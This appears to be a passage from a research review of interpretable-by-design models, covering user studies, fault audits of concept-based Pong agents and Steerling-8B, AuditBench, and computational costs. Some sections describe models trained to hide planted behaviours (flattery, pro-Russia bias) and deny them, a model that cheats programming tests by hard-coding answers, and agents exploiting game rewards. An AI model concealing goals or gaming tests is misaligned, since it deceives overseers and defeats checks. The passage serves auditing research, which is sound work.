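Hase and Bansal tested whether participants' ratings of an explanation predicted whether their next guess was correct. They found no evidence of this on the film reviews, where accuracy differed by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points when the rating was 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale.

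*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) introduces networks that use only a few features or named groups of features for each input. In a user study about helping struggling students, participants found these networks' explanations more useful and easier to act on than those of other readable models. This is evidence that people like the design, but it doesn't show that they can predict the model's output or spot its errors.

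Concept bottlenecks need the same kind of test, because no person made the corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would have to show doctors X-rays on which the model misreads a concept, then count how often the doctors correct that concept and how often they change one the model read correctly.

### Whether volunteers can stand in for auditors

Most of these participants were members of the public who worked quickly. Those in the HIVE studies spent between 7 and 14 minutes on average and rated their knowledge of machine learning between "have heard about" and "know the basics". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so participants earned nothing extra for working out the sum. An auditor might have days, as the OpenAI researchers did when tracing their circuits, and would choose which inputs to try.

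In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by reading the same weights that seem to have distracted participants from an error. They saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, and invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. They say the fault would have been harder to find with a hidden model. This is only an anecdote, since nobody tested whether a second team would find the same fault with the hidden model.

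People trained to work with models can still misplace their trust. The 2021 version of the paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. One of the tools builds additive models, which people can read because each feature contributes separately to the output.

Results from volunteers are probably a reasonable guide to how the public will use a model's advice, but a poor one to how well an auditor can search for faults. In the apartment study, the volunteers had to notice an error in a single case while doing something else, whereas an auditor starts by assuming that there are errors.

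### Language models as simulated users

These tests would cost much less with language models in place of participants, which is how Korznikov and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions. But the apartment results give a reason to doubt that simulated users would rank designs in the same order as people.

A language model that can do arithmetic could apply eight weights almost as accurately as two, so it would probably not reproduce the rise in people's errors from $132,000 to $261,000. A designer who relied on it might conclude that eight visible weights are as helpful as two. The language model might also notice a third bathroom that people overlook on a crowded screen. It can often produce the true answer on its own, so a test that isn't balanced between right and wrong outputs from the audited model would overstate how well the language model predicts the audited model.

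To check whether language models can stand in for people, researchers could give both the same items under every condition of an experiment and see whether the same conditions come out best. Similar average accuracy would not be enough, because different designs could still help each group. Agreement with people matters less if the auditor will use a language model to read the features, in which case the language model's own score is the one to measure.

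## Finding faults in models with readable features

To score an audit, researchers need a model with a known fault. They can plant the fault themselves or use one they have already confirmed by other means. They also set a limit on time or computation and decide what the auditor may do, such as chat with the model, read its internals or search its training data. A blinded auditor doesn't know in advance what the fault is.

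The researchers then count the faults found, the false alarms and the successful repairs. A repair succeeds if the fault disappears on inputs the auditor didn't use when making it, and the model's other abilities survive. Suppose auditors examine 20 designed models and 20 ordinary ones, with a planted fault in half of each group, and get these invented results:

| | Designed models | Ordinary models |
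|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound models flagged, out of 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 57% | 86% |
| Faults repaired | 6 | 2 |

The designed models look better in the first row and worse in the second. Readable features give an auditor more to suspect, and some of those suspicions will be wrong. Whether the extra suspicions matter depends on how much work it takes to check one. The last row could matter more than the first two, because a fault may be easier to remove if an auditor can locate it inside the model.

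### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. A player scores when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The final score is a player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes those that lead to a higher score more likely.

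Their ordinary agent was a neural network that received the last four frames of the game as pictures and chose a move. Their concept-based agent worked in steps:

1. It received a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turned the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle.
3. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, chose the move from those relations.

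The researchers trained a small neural network on the relations, then fitted the tree to imitate it. The tree itself plays the game, so its readers can see the actual rule that chooses the moves.

When Delfosse and colleagues read the Pong tree, they found that the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. One question in the published example is whether that distance is greater than 24 pixels.

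This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a steadier cue. As with the red circles and blue squares, two cues matched throughout training and the agent learned to rely on the wrong one.

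Delfosse and colleagues then tested their agents on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent played as usual but was invisible. In the normal game, the ordinary agent had averaged 16.4 and the concept-based agent 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7.

The ordinary agent might do badly against a hidden opponent simply because a missing paddle makes every frame unlike those in training. The other version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so that only its connection with the ball is broken. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a later summary of the work, reports that the ordinary agents also performed worse in this version and chose counterintuitive moves.

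The researchers had also made importance maps, similar to GradCAM's heatmaps, for the ordinary agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. An auditor who relied on these maps would probably have approved the agents.

This is good evidence that a readable rule can expose a fault that a common tool for ordinary networks misses. But it falls short of a scored audit, because the people who built the agent also inspected it and didn't report how many other suspicions they had or how long the search took. As with the bracket circuit, the readable rule helped mainly by leading them to a test that works on either kind of model. Nobody checked whether a team with only the ordinary agent would have thought of that test.

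### Repairing the agent

To repair the concept-based agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, which took just under six hours. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play when the opponent was hidden. It won by returning the ball at steep angles that the opponent struggled to reach. The researchers also removed some other concepts, such as colour, but removing the opponent's position is the obvious reason for the change.

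The repair depended on how the agent got its list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues used a program called OCAtari, which read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, instead of training the agent to find them in the picture. The value for the ball's position therefore contained only the ball's position, and deleting the opponent removed all direct information about it. If a network had estimated the positions as part of joint training, the ball's value could also have contained information about the opponent's position, and deleting the concept named "opponent" would not have removed that information.

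It is also unclear how much harder the ordinary agent would have been to repair. Someone who knew of the fault could blank out the opponent's paddle in every training frame and retrain the network. Delfosse and colleagues did not report trying this.

The researchers tested their agents on nine games in total. In the table, "edited" means they removed concepts they considered unimportant. In Kangaroo and Skiing, they also gave the edited agent extra rewards. Higher scores are better, and each agent's score is an average over three training runs.

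| Game | Ordinary agent | Concept-based agent | Concept-based agent, edited | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 23.1 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 |
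| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 |

Before editing, the concept-based agents did about as well as the ordinary ones or better. But the ordinary agents may be a weak standard in some games. The researchers' ordinary agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo under older game settings, but the researchers report no results for concept-based agents under those settings.

Editing lowered the Boxing score from 97.1 to 69.0. The removed information included each object's previous position, which may help a boxer judge which way its opponent is moving. An auditor who deletes a concept because it looks irrelevant can damage a working model.

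In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both kinds of agent learned to stay there and punch. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the young kangaroo, the edited agent completed the level. In Skiing, they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags it had to pass between, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

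These repairs used the object positions but not the agent's readable rule. Someone could calculate the same rewards from OCAtari's list and use them to train an ordinary network. The Kangaroo fault is also obvious from watching the agent play, so Pong seems to be the only one of these cases where reading the tree was important for finding the fault.

### When the agent has to find the objects itself

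In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a version of the same design that learns to find objects from pixels, without labels, and chooses its moves using if-then rules instead of a tree. The table gives their best result for each combination.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with objects supplied | 15.0 | 91.2 |
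| Rules, with objects learned from pixels | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary network, from pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

Learning the objects made little difference in Pong but lowered the score by almost 40 points in Boxing. Grandien and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next.

For an auditor, the more serious problem is that the rules don't show these errors. In Pong, the object finder often missed the ball. A rule such as "move up if the ball is above the paddle" is sensible, but the agent will make the wrong move if the ball's position is wrong. The object finder is a neural network with no readable parts, so someone has to audit it separately, for example by comparing its output with OCAtari's.

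The results also show why it matters which part of the system makes the decisions. In one Pong setup with supplied objects, the neural network scored 17.4, but the rules meant to imitate it scored 4.8. An auditor who read the rules while the network played the game would be studying a different and much worse player.

### Tracing and suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) applies the same idea of reading and editing concepts to a language model. It demonstrates an audit of Steerling-8B, which adds named concepts together just before its output.

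The demonstration starts with a harmful output, such as instructions for something dangerous. The researchers look up which concepts contributed to it and retrieve similar training passages, each with a similarity score between 0 and 1. To change the output, they can either suppress the active concepts or record the pattern of concepts behind a refusal and copy it over the pattern for the harmful request. In the published example, copying turns a dangerous answer into a one-line refusal.

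Guide Labs tested this on a sample of harmful prompts from WildGuard, a public dataset. The share that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. When Guide Labs instead trained another model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 examples of corrected behaviour, the effect was smaller.

The drop shows that changing the concepts changes what the model writes, but not that the audit found the cause of the harmful answers. Copying the pattern of a refusal should produce a refusal whatever caused the original answer, so it requires no diagnosis. Guide Labs gives one combined figure for suppression and copying, so the effect of suppressing the suspected concepts alone is unclear. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts would be a useful control, because any large enough disturbance might stop a model from giving coherent instructions.

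The report also has no equivalent of the sound models in the scoring example. A model that refused every request would produce no harmful answers, so the researchers would need to count how many harmless requests the changed model refused. Because LLaMA-8B is a different model, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in that comparison comes from the method.

Tracing an output to training documents has a similar weakness. Madsen and colleagues acknowledged this when they warned that resemblance is not evidence of cause. One of Guide Labs' examples is a sentence proposing to prove by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. The retrieved passages include one about disproving a claim with a counterexample, which is a different method. The subject is related, but someone would have to remove that passage and retrain the model to learn whether it had any influence.

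Guide Labs calls the results "an early point in a broader direction" and notes that they depend on the quality of the concepts. The company could get stronger evidence by having one team plant a fault in Steerling-8B and another try to find it, with and without access to the concepts.

### Audits of ordinary models with planted behaviours

Researchers have run tests of this kind on ordinary language models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. They asked four blinded teams to find the goal, and three did.

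A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the teams with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. This auditor found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic considers the interpretability tools and the search of the training data key to the auditor's success, although it had used the same game to develop the auditor.

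Another of its auditors looked for worrying behaviour of any kind and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to review, so the reviewer did part of the work of ruling out false alarms.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

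The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had to submit ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Successful audits |
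|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, or similar, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools collected a wide range of outputs from prompts the auditor would not have written itself, without using the model's internals. When the auditor had the same techniques without a helper, it often neglected them. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the auditor never used it.

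The effect of tools that read or change a model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and by 3.8 on the conversation-trained ones.

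This may explain why Anthropic's earlier auditor benefited so much from its interpretability tools. It audited only one model, and Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed their document-training method from the work that produced that model. A tool's success on one model is weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

### From a readable clue to a diagnosis

One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which gives an auditor a list of labelled features, much as a designed model would. Two cases from AuditBench show how such a list can help or fail.

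In the first case, the target had learned to criticise laws that regulate AI. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and regulation, which led the auditor to ask about policy, and the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. When the auditor could choose how the model's replies began and had a helper to write the prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

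In the second, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder identified a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed the fault.

The researchers had to filter the autoencoder's output heavily because much of it was noise. A model with designed features, whose concepts people chose in advance, might give a cleaner list. But the auditor in the programming case already had a good label and still didn't reach the right hypothesis. An auditor can use a true label such as "programming tests" to decide where to look, but many different faults could be there.

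Internal tools can also create false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards honesty, its answers often described faults it didn't have, and the auditor spent some of its limited budget investigating them. The scoring reflects this wasted effort only indirectly. Every target had a planted behaviour, and nine of the ten guesses could be wrong without penalty, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report faults in a model that has none. False alarms would be hard to count precisely anyway, because Llama may have had faults before anyone planted one.

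Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and recognisable part of it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) exploits this by comparing a model's weights before and after such training and isolating the main direction of change. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out, and there might be no earlier version of the model without the fault to use for comparison.

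### Faults that the concepts don't cover

The Pong fault was easy to find in a readable model because the opponent was on the list of objects and readers could see where the tree used it. Other faults may involve something that nobody listed.

Suppose the worst arthritis cases in the invented knee model's training data came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint stripe on the image. "Stripe" is not one of the model's concepts, but it helps to predict the grade. The model's design determines how much of this fault an auditor can see.

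| Design | How the stripe can affect the grade | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | By making the model misread a concept | "Spur present" on striped images of knees without a spur |
| Strict bottleneck with soft values | By shifting a concept's exact value | A spur value of 0.8 instead of 0.6, both of which round to the correct answer |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | Through an unlabelled value | A contribution to the score with no name |

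An auditor with correct concept labels can catch the first version by checking the concepts on images from that hospital, but the same check finds nothing wrong in the second. With the side channel, the auditor may be able to see that something unnamed is raising the score but can't tell that it is a stripe. Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts and residual pose the same problem. Because its sums are exact, though, an auditor can work out how much of each score comes from those parts and could start with the outputs where that share is largest.

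Delfosse and colleagues left out any unlabelled channel so that people could understand the whole decision, although an earlier concept-based agent for games had included one. They took object positions from the game's memory, so a cue that wasn't on the agent's list of features couldn't influence it. This can also deprive the agent of information it needs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls. An agent restricted to that list would make mistakes that people couldn't explain by reading its decision tree, because the tree contains no information about the walls.

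A fault can also be a link between concepts that are all on the list. One AuditBench model praises the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality and treats everyone else normally. If Steerling-8B had this fault, its concept layer might show high activation for praise and perhaps for Anthropic. The layer would not show that one had caused the other, because it covers only the model's last step. An auditor would have to find the pattern by comparing the model's answers to different users, as with an ordinary model.

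None of these studies gave blinded auditors both designed and ordinary models with the same planted faults. AuditBench used only ordinary models, Guide Labs examined only its own model, and Delfosse and colleagues compared both kinds of agent but did not blind anyone or count false alarms. In a fair comparison, different people should plant the faults and write the concept list. Designers who knew that a fault involved the opponent's paddle could add "opponent" to the list, and the audit would then show only that people can find faults involving concepts they have already named.

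## What designed features cost in learning performance

The reported effects of designed features range from a drop in accuracy of under half a percentage point to a thousandfold increase in computation. The designs differ, but much of this range depends on what researchers hold fixed when they compare a designed model with an ordinary one. They can give both models the same data, the same number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the same amount of computation, then compare the results. Or they can train both to the same loss and compare the resources each needed.

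### One model, several costs

Mack and colleagues compared their larger ParityTransformer, whose MLP layers read only a few active features at a time, with an ordinary transformer of the same size. They trained the ordinary model until its loss was within 1% of the ParityTransformer's.

| Measure | ParityTransformer compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Parameters | About the same (1.3 billion) |
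| Time per training token | 1.22 times as long |
| Training tokens needed | 6.7 times as many (20 billion against 3 billion) |
| Total training time | About 8 times as long (1.22 × 6.7) |

A developer who wants a model of this quality would pay about eight times as much with this design, though someone could call it only 22% more expensive based on the first two rows alone. The third row would matter most to a developer with little text. If a specialised field had only 3 billion tokens of text, faster hardware would not make up for the shortage.

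The time per token is low because the model computes its fixed feature directions as needed. A simpler bottleneck that stored its directions and searched all of them took 3.15 times as long per token as the ordinary model at this size. This design avoids most of that extra time, but it still needs far more text than the ordinary model.

Mack and colleagues report that their 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 8–14 times the total training time of an ordinary model, but their figures suggest that this range covers two model sizes. For a 205-million-parameter version, the ratios are 9.4 for tokens and 1.47 for time per token, which multiply to about 14. A variant of this smaller model with an extra level of features matched the ordinary model's loss almost exactly, but it took 2.06 times as long per token, which raised the total ratio to about 19. The ratio was lower for the larger model, though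 two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The accuracy gap in concept bottlenecks

For concept bottlenecks, the cleanest comparison holds fixed the image encoder, the pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues used the same encoder's output to compare a concept bottleneck with an ordinary linear classifier applied directly to those numbers.

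They also tried to narrow the gap by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The ordinary classifier was the teacher. A training label identifies a picture only as a lynx, but a teacher might give "lynx" a probability of 0.6, "tabby cat" 0.3 and "lorry" almost none. The researchers trained the bottleneck to match both the labels and the teacher's probabilities, which they first flattened to give the less likely answers more influence.

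| Dataset | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Ordinary classifier | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

Distillation narrowed the gap on both datasets, but most of it remained. It trained only the bottleneck's last stage and left the concept estimates unchanged, so the gain must come from better use of the information already in those estimates. Some of that information may be unrelated to the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage.

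A smaller accuracy gap isn't always a better result. The purely linear bottlenecks described earlier score well even with random strings as concepts. Adding a non-linear step lowers accuracy somewhat, but irrelevant concepts then reduce it by about 25 points on ImageNet100. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from using a bottleneck that restricts the model at all.

The quality of the concept scores can matter more than distillation. Tapli and colleagues trained their bottlenecks to reproduce scores from a network that matches images to text, and tried four such networks with each of four image encoders. The table shows ImageNet100 results for the best and worst matching networks.

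| Image encoder | Ordinary classifier | Best bottleneck | Worst bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30% | 90.12% | 85.56% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 93.56% |

With ResNet, changing the matching network cut the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. With the strongest encoder and the best matching network, the gap was only 0.42 points, but the error rate still rose from 3.44% to 3.86%, or about 12% more mistakes. The test covers only 100 kinds of object, and the gap on Places365 is much larger, so strong encoders may not close the gap everywhere.

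The same researchers report 92.50% accuracy on CIFAR100, another image dataset, compared with 65.13% for an earlier concept bottleneck called LFCBM. The difference is a poor measure of progress in bottleneck design because it also reflects a change of encoder. They used the Perception Encoder for their own model and took the LFCBM figure from its original paper.

A designer can get some idea of whether a concept list suits a dataset before training anything. Tapli and colleagues take the 100 concepts that score highest for a picture, convert the scores into shares that add to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares. If all 100 concepts scored equally, the entropy would be ln 100, or about 4.61. Lower values mean a few concepts stand out.

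| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Terms from Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The measure ranks the lists correctly, but on the bird data the list of attributes chosen by people scores only slightly better than the Roman law list. The scores also depend on the matching network, so no single threshold for a good list applies everywhere.

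### Why weight-sparse models need so much computation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of roughly equal capability, both to train and to run. This is a broad estimate for their current methods. Better software could reduce the figure, but they argue that dense models will always run more efficiently on hardware.

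A model with only one nonzero weight in a thousand needs far less arithmetic on paper, but the graphics chips that train these models get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. In a matrix of a million entries with only a thousand scattered nonzeros, nearly every block contains mostly zeros, and the Tensor Cores multiply them anyway.

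The general-purpose units can skip the zeros. Going by arithmetic speed alone, this should be faster than using the Tensor Cores once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, because the general-purpose units run at about 6% of the Tensor Cores' speed (60/989). Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, probably because collecting scattered numbers from memory takes time too. Tensor Cores can also run faster when every group of four weights has at least two zeros, but the speedup is at most twofold.

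Training adds costs that skipping zeros doesn't remove:

- Each step calculates an update for all million entries, although only a thousand will stay nonzero.
- The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero.
- The gradual change from a dense model to a sparse one takes up half of training, or 80% for the largest and sparsest models.
- Many neurons stop responding to anything, which wastes part of the model.

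Gao and colleagues think further research could reduce several of these drawbacks, but they are more pessimistic about the chips. Hardware built for sparse models would need wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for arithmetic.

Using more computation to train the sparse models for longer improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Widening the models improved predictions and made the circuits smaller, which is why the researchers think scale is worth pursuing despite the computation it requires.

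They conclude that sparse training will not produce readable models at the frontier. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in stronger dense ones. Another option is to connect a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

### Steerling-8B at equal computation

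Madsen and colleagues tested the cost of their concept layer by training language models with and without it. They did this for models that write from left to right and for diffusion models, and used the same training data throughout. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a budget of computation and train four to six models of different sizes on it. A larger model uses more computation per token, so it sees less text.
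2. Fit a curve through the resulting losses. Its lowest point estimates the best loss that the budget can buy.
3. Repeat for four budgets and fit a power law, loss = a × C^α, where C is the computation and α is negative.

The concept layer's computation counts towards the budget, so using a larger model can't mask any drop in learning performance the layer causes. The table gives each fitted exponent and the fall in loss it implies for ten times as much computation.

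| Type of model | Without the concept layer | With the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | α = −0.060 (12.9% lower loss) | α = −0.070 (14.9% lower loss) |
| Diffusion | α = −0.053 (11.5% lower loss) | α = −0.072 (15.3% lower loss) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the effect in one place as a small, fixed offset in the exponents for each type of model, and in another as at most a fixed offset in the loss. These claims differ because, if the exponents differ, the gap between the losses changes as computation grows. According to these fits, models with the concept layer improve faster, so any early disadvantage would shrink and eventually become an advantage.

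The researchers doubt that the faster improvement would last. Their concept list has more than 33,000 entries at every model size, which raises the smallest model from 9.2 million parameters to 82.8 million. Most of the extra parameters do little for prediction at that size, so the smallest concept models start with unusually high losses and have more room to improve. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer accounts for only about 4% of the parameters.

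Steerling-8B's loss supports this explanation. A plain power law fitted to the smaller concept models predicted a loss of 2.25, and one that allows for a minimum achievable loss predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. Improvement had slowed at the larger scale, so the steep exponents don't reliably predict the loss of large models.

The comparison is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly over the compute budgets tested. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's size, because exponents don't show how much loss the concept layer adds at a given budget. The largest budget tested was about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, while training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², so any figure for the layer's penalty at eight billion parameters is an extrapolation.

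These budgets also exclude labelling the training text. The annotator was based on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the text contained 1.24 trillion tokens. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, one pass over the text takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the training computation. Automatic labelling therefore adds little computation here, but a design that needed people to label its concepts could cost much more.

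### What the benchmark scores can show

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
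| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below that average, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report, and 16 points below the best of the six. This is a respectable result for the computation it used, and it shows that an eight-billion-parameter model with a concept layer can still be useful.

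But the comparison can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training text and methods. Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where it scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. It scored 14.0 on GSM8K before mid-training, which added much more mathematics and code. Its lead probably comes more from this extra training than from any model's design.

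Another training choice had an effect of similar size. Guide Labs at first increased the share of hidden tokens in Steerling-8B's training text as the run went on. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. Two short runs that differed only in how much text they hid, a setting unrelated to concepts, scored 28.0 and 41.6 on MMLU. Only the equal-computation comparison holds such choices fixed and so isolates the concept layer's effect on performance.

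A similarly controlled test of steering training compared two 10-billion-token runs that started from the same model, with the steering phases added to only one. The average score over five benchmarks was 52.0% without steering training and 51.9% with it. Two runs can't rule out a small loss, but steering training appears to reduce performance very little, if at all, once the concept layer is in place.

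### When structure helps learning

Designed features reduce performance least when the data already consist of named features. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She considered it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

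A table already contains the concepts a model uses, but in a picture a detector has to find them first. The detector's mistakes limit every later step, as they did for the rule-based agent that had to find the objects in Boxing itself.

Structure can also reduce the data a model needs, because it leaves fewer rules to choose from. Suppose each example has 100 yes-or-no properties, and a designer knows that the answer depends on only three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three properties and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about 41 million candidate rules in total.

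Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases. The probability that it nevertheless fits n random examples is less than e^(−εn). With N candidates, the probability that any such rule fits all the examples is therefore less than N × e^(−εn). To keep this at or below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The table shows the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

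| Properties available | Properties used | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 411 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 688 |
| 100 | 6 | 1,366 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many properties raises the data requirement by only two thirds, while using six properties instead of three more than triples it. SparXnet, a neural network design from 2025, has a similar bound. It learns a separate curve for each of a few selected inputs and adds the results. The bound on the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs selected, but only with the logarithm of the number available.

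Liang and colleagues' drawing networks showed a related saving in practice, since they needed far fewer dots once their training data included stripes.

All these savings depend on the designer choosing the right structure. The calculation above assumes that one of the 41 million rules fits every case. If the answer also depends on a fourth property, the designer has ruled out the correct rule, and the model cannot learn it even with more data. This is why the strict bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues withheld three quarters of the bird attributes.

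An incomplete concept list may also explain part of the gap on Places365. Telling one kind of room from another can depend on layout and proportion, which a list of short phrases describes poorly.

### Costs by design

The table brings the main measurements together. In every row, the people who measured the cost also built the design.

| Design | What they held fixed | Cost | Scale tested | Who measured it |
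|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Image encoder and training pictures | 9.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet100 and 13.7 on Places365; 5.8 and 11.9 with distillation | 100 and 365 classes | Tapli and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck with the strongest encoder and best matching network | Image encoder and training pictures | 0.4 points of accuracy | 100 classes | Tapli and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Capability, roughly | 100–1,000 times the computation, by estimate | Small models of Python code | Gao and colleagues |
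| ParityTransformer | Size, and loss to within about 1% | About 8 times the training time for the larger model and 14–19 times for the smaller | 1.3 billion and 205 million parameters | Mack and colleagues (totals calculated from their figures) |
| Concept layer in a language model | Computation and training data | A small, fixed offset, by their account | Up to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations | Madsen and colleagues |
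| Steerling-8B against other open models | Approximate size only | Average score 11% lower, with 2–16 times less computation | 8 billion parameters | Madsen and colleagues |
| Steering training in Steerling-8B | Starting model and number of tokens | 0.1 points on average over five benchmarks | 10 billion tokens of further training | Madsen and colleagues |
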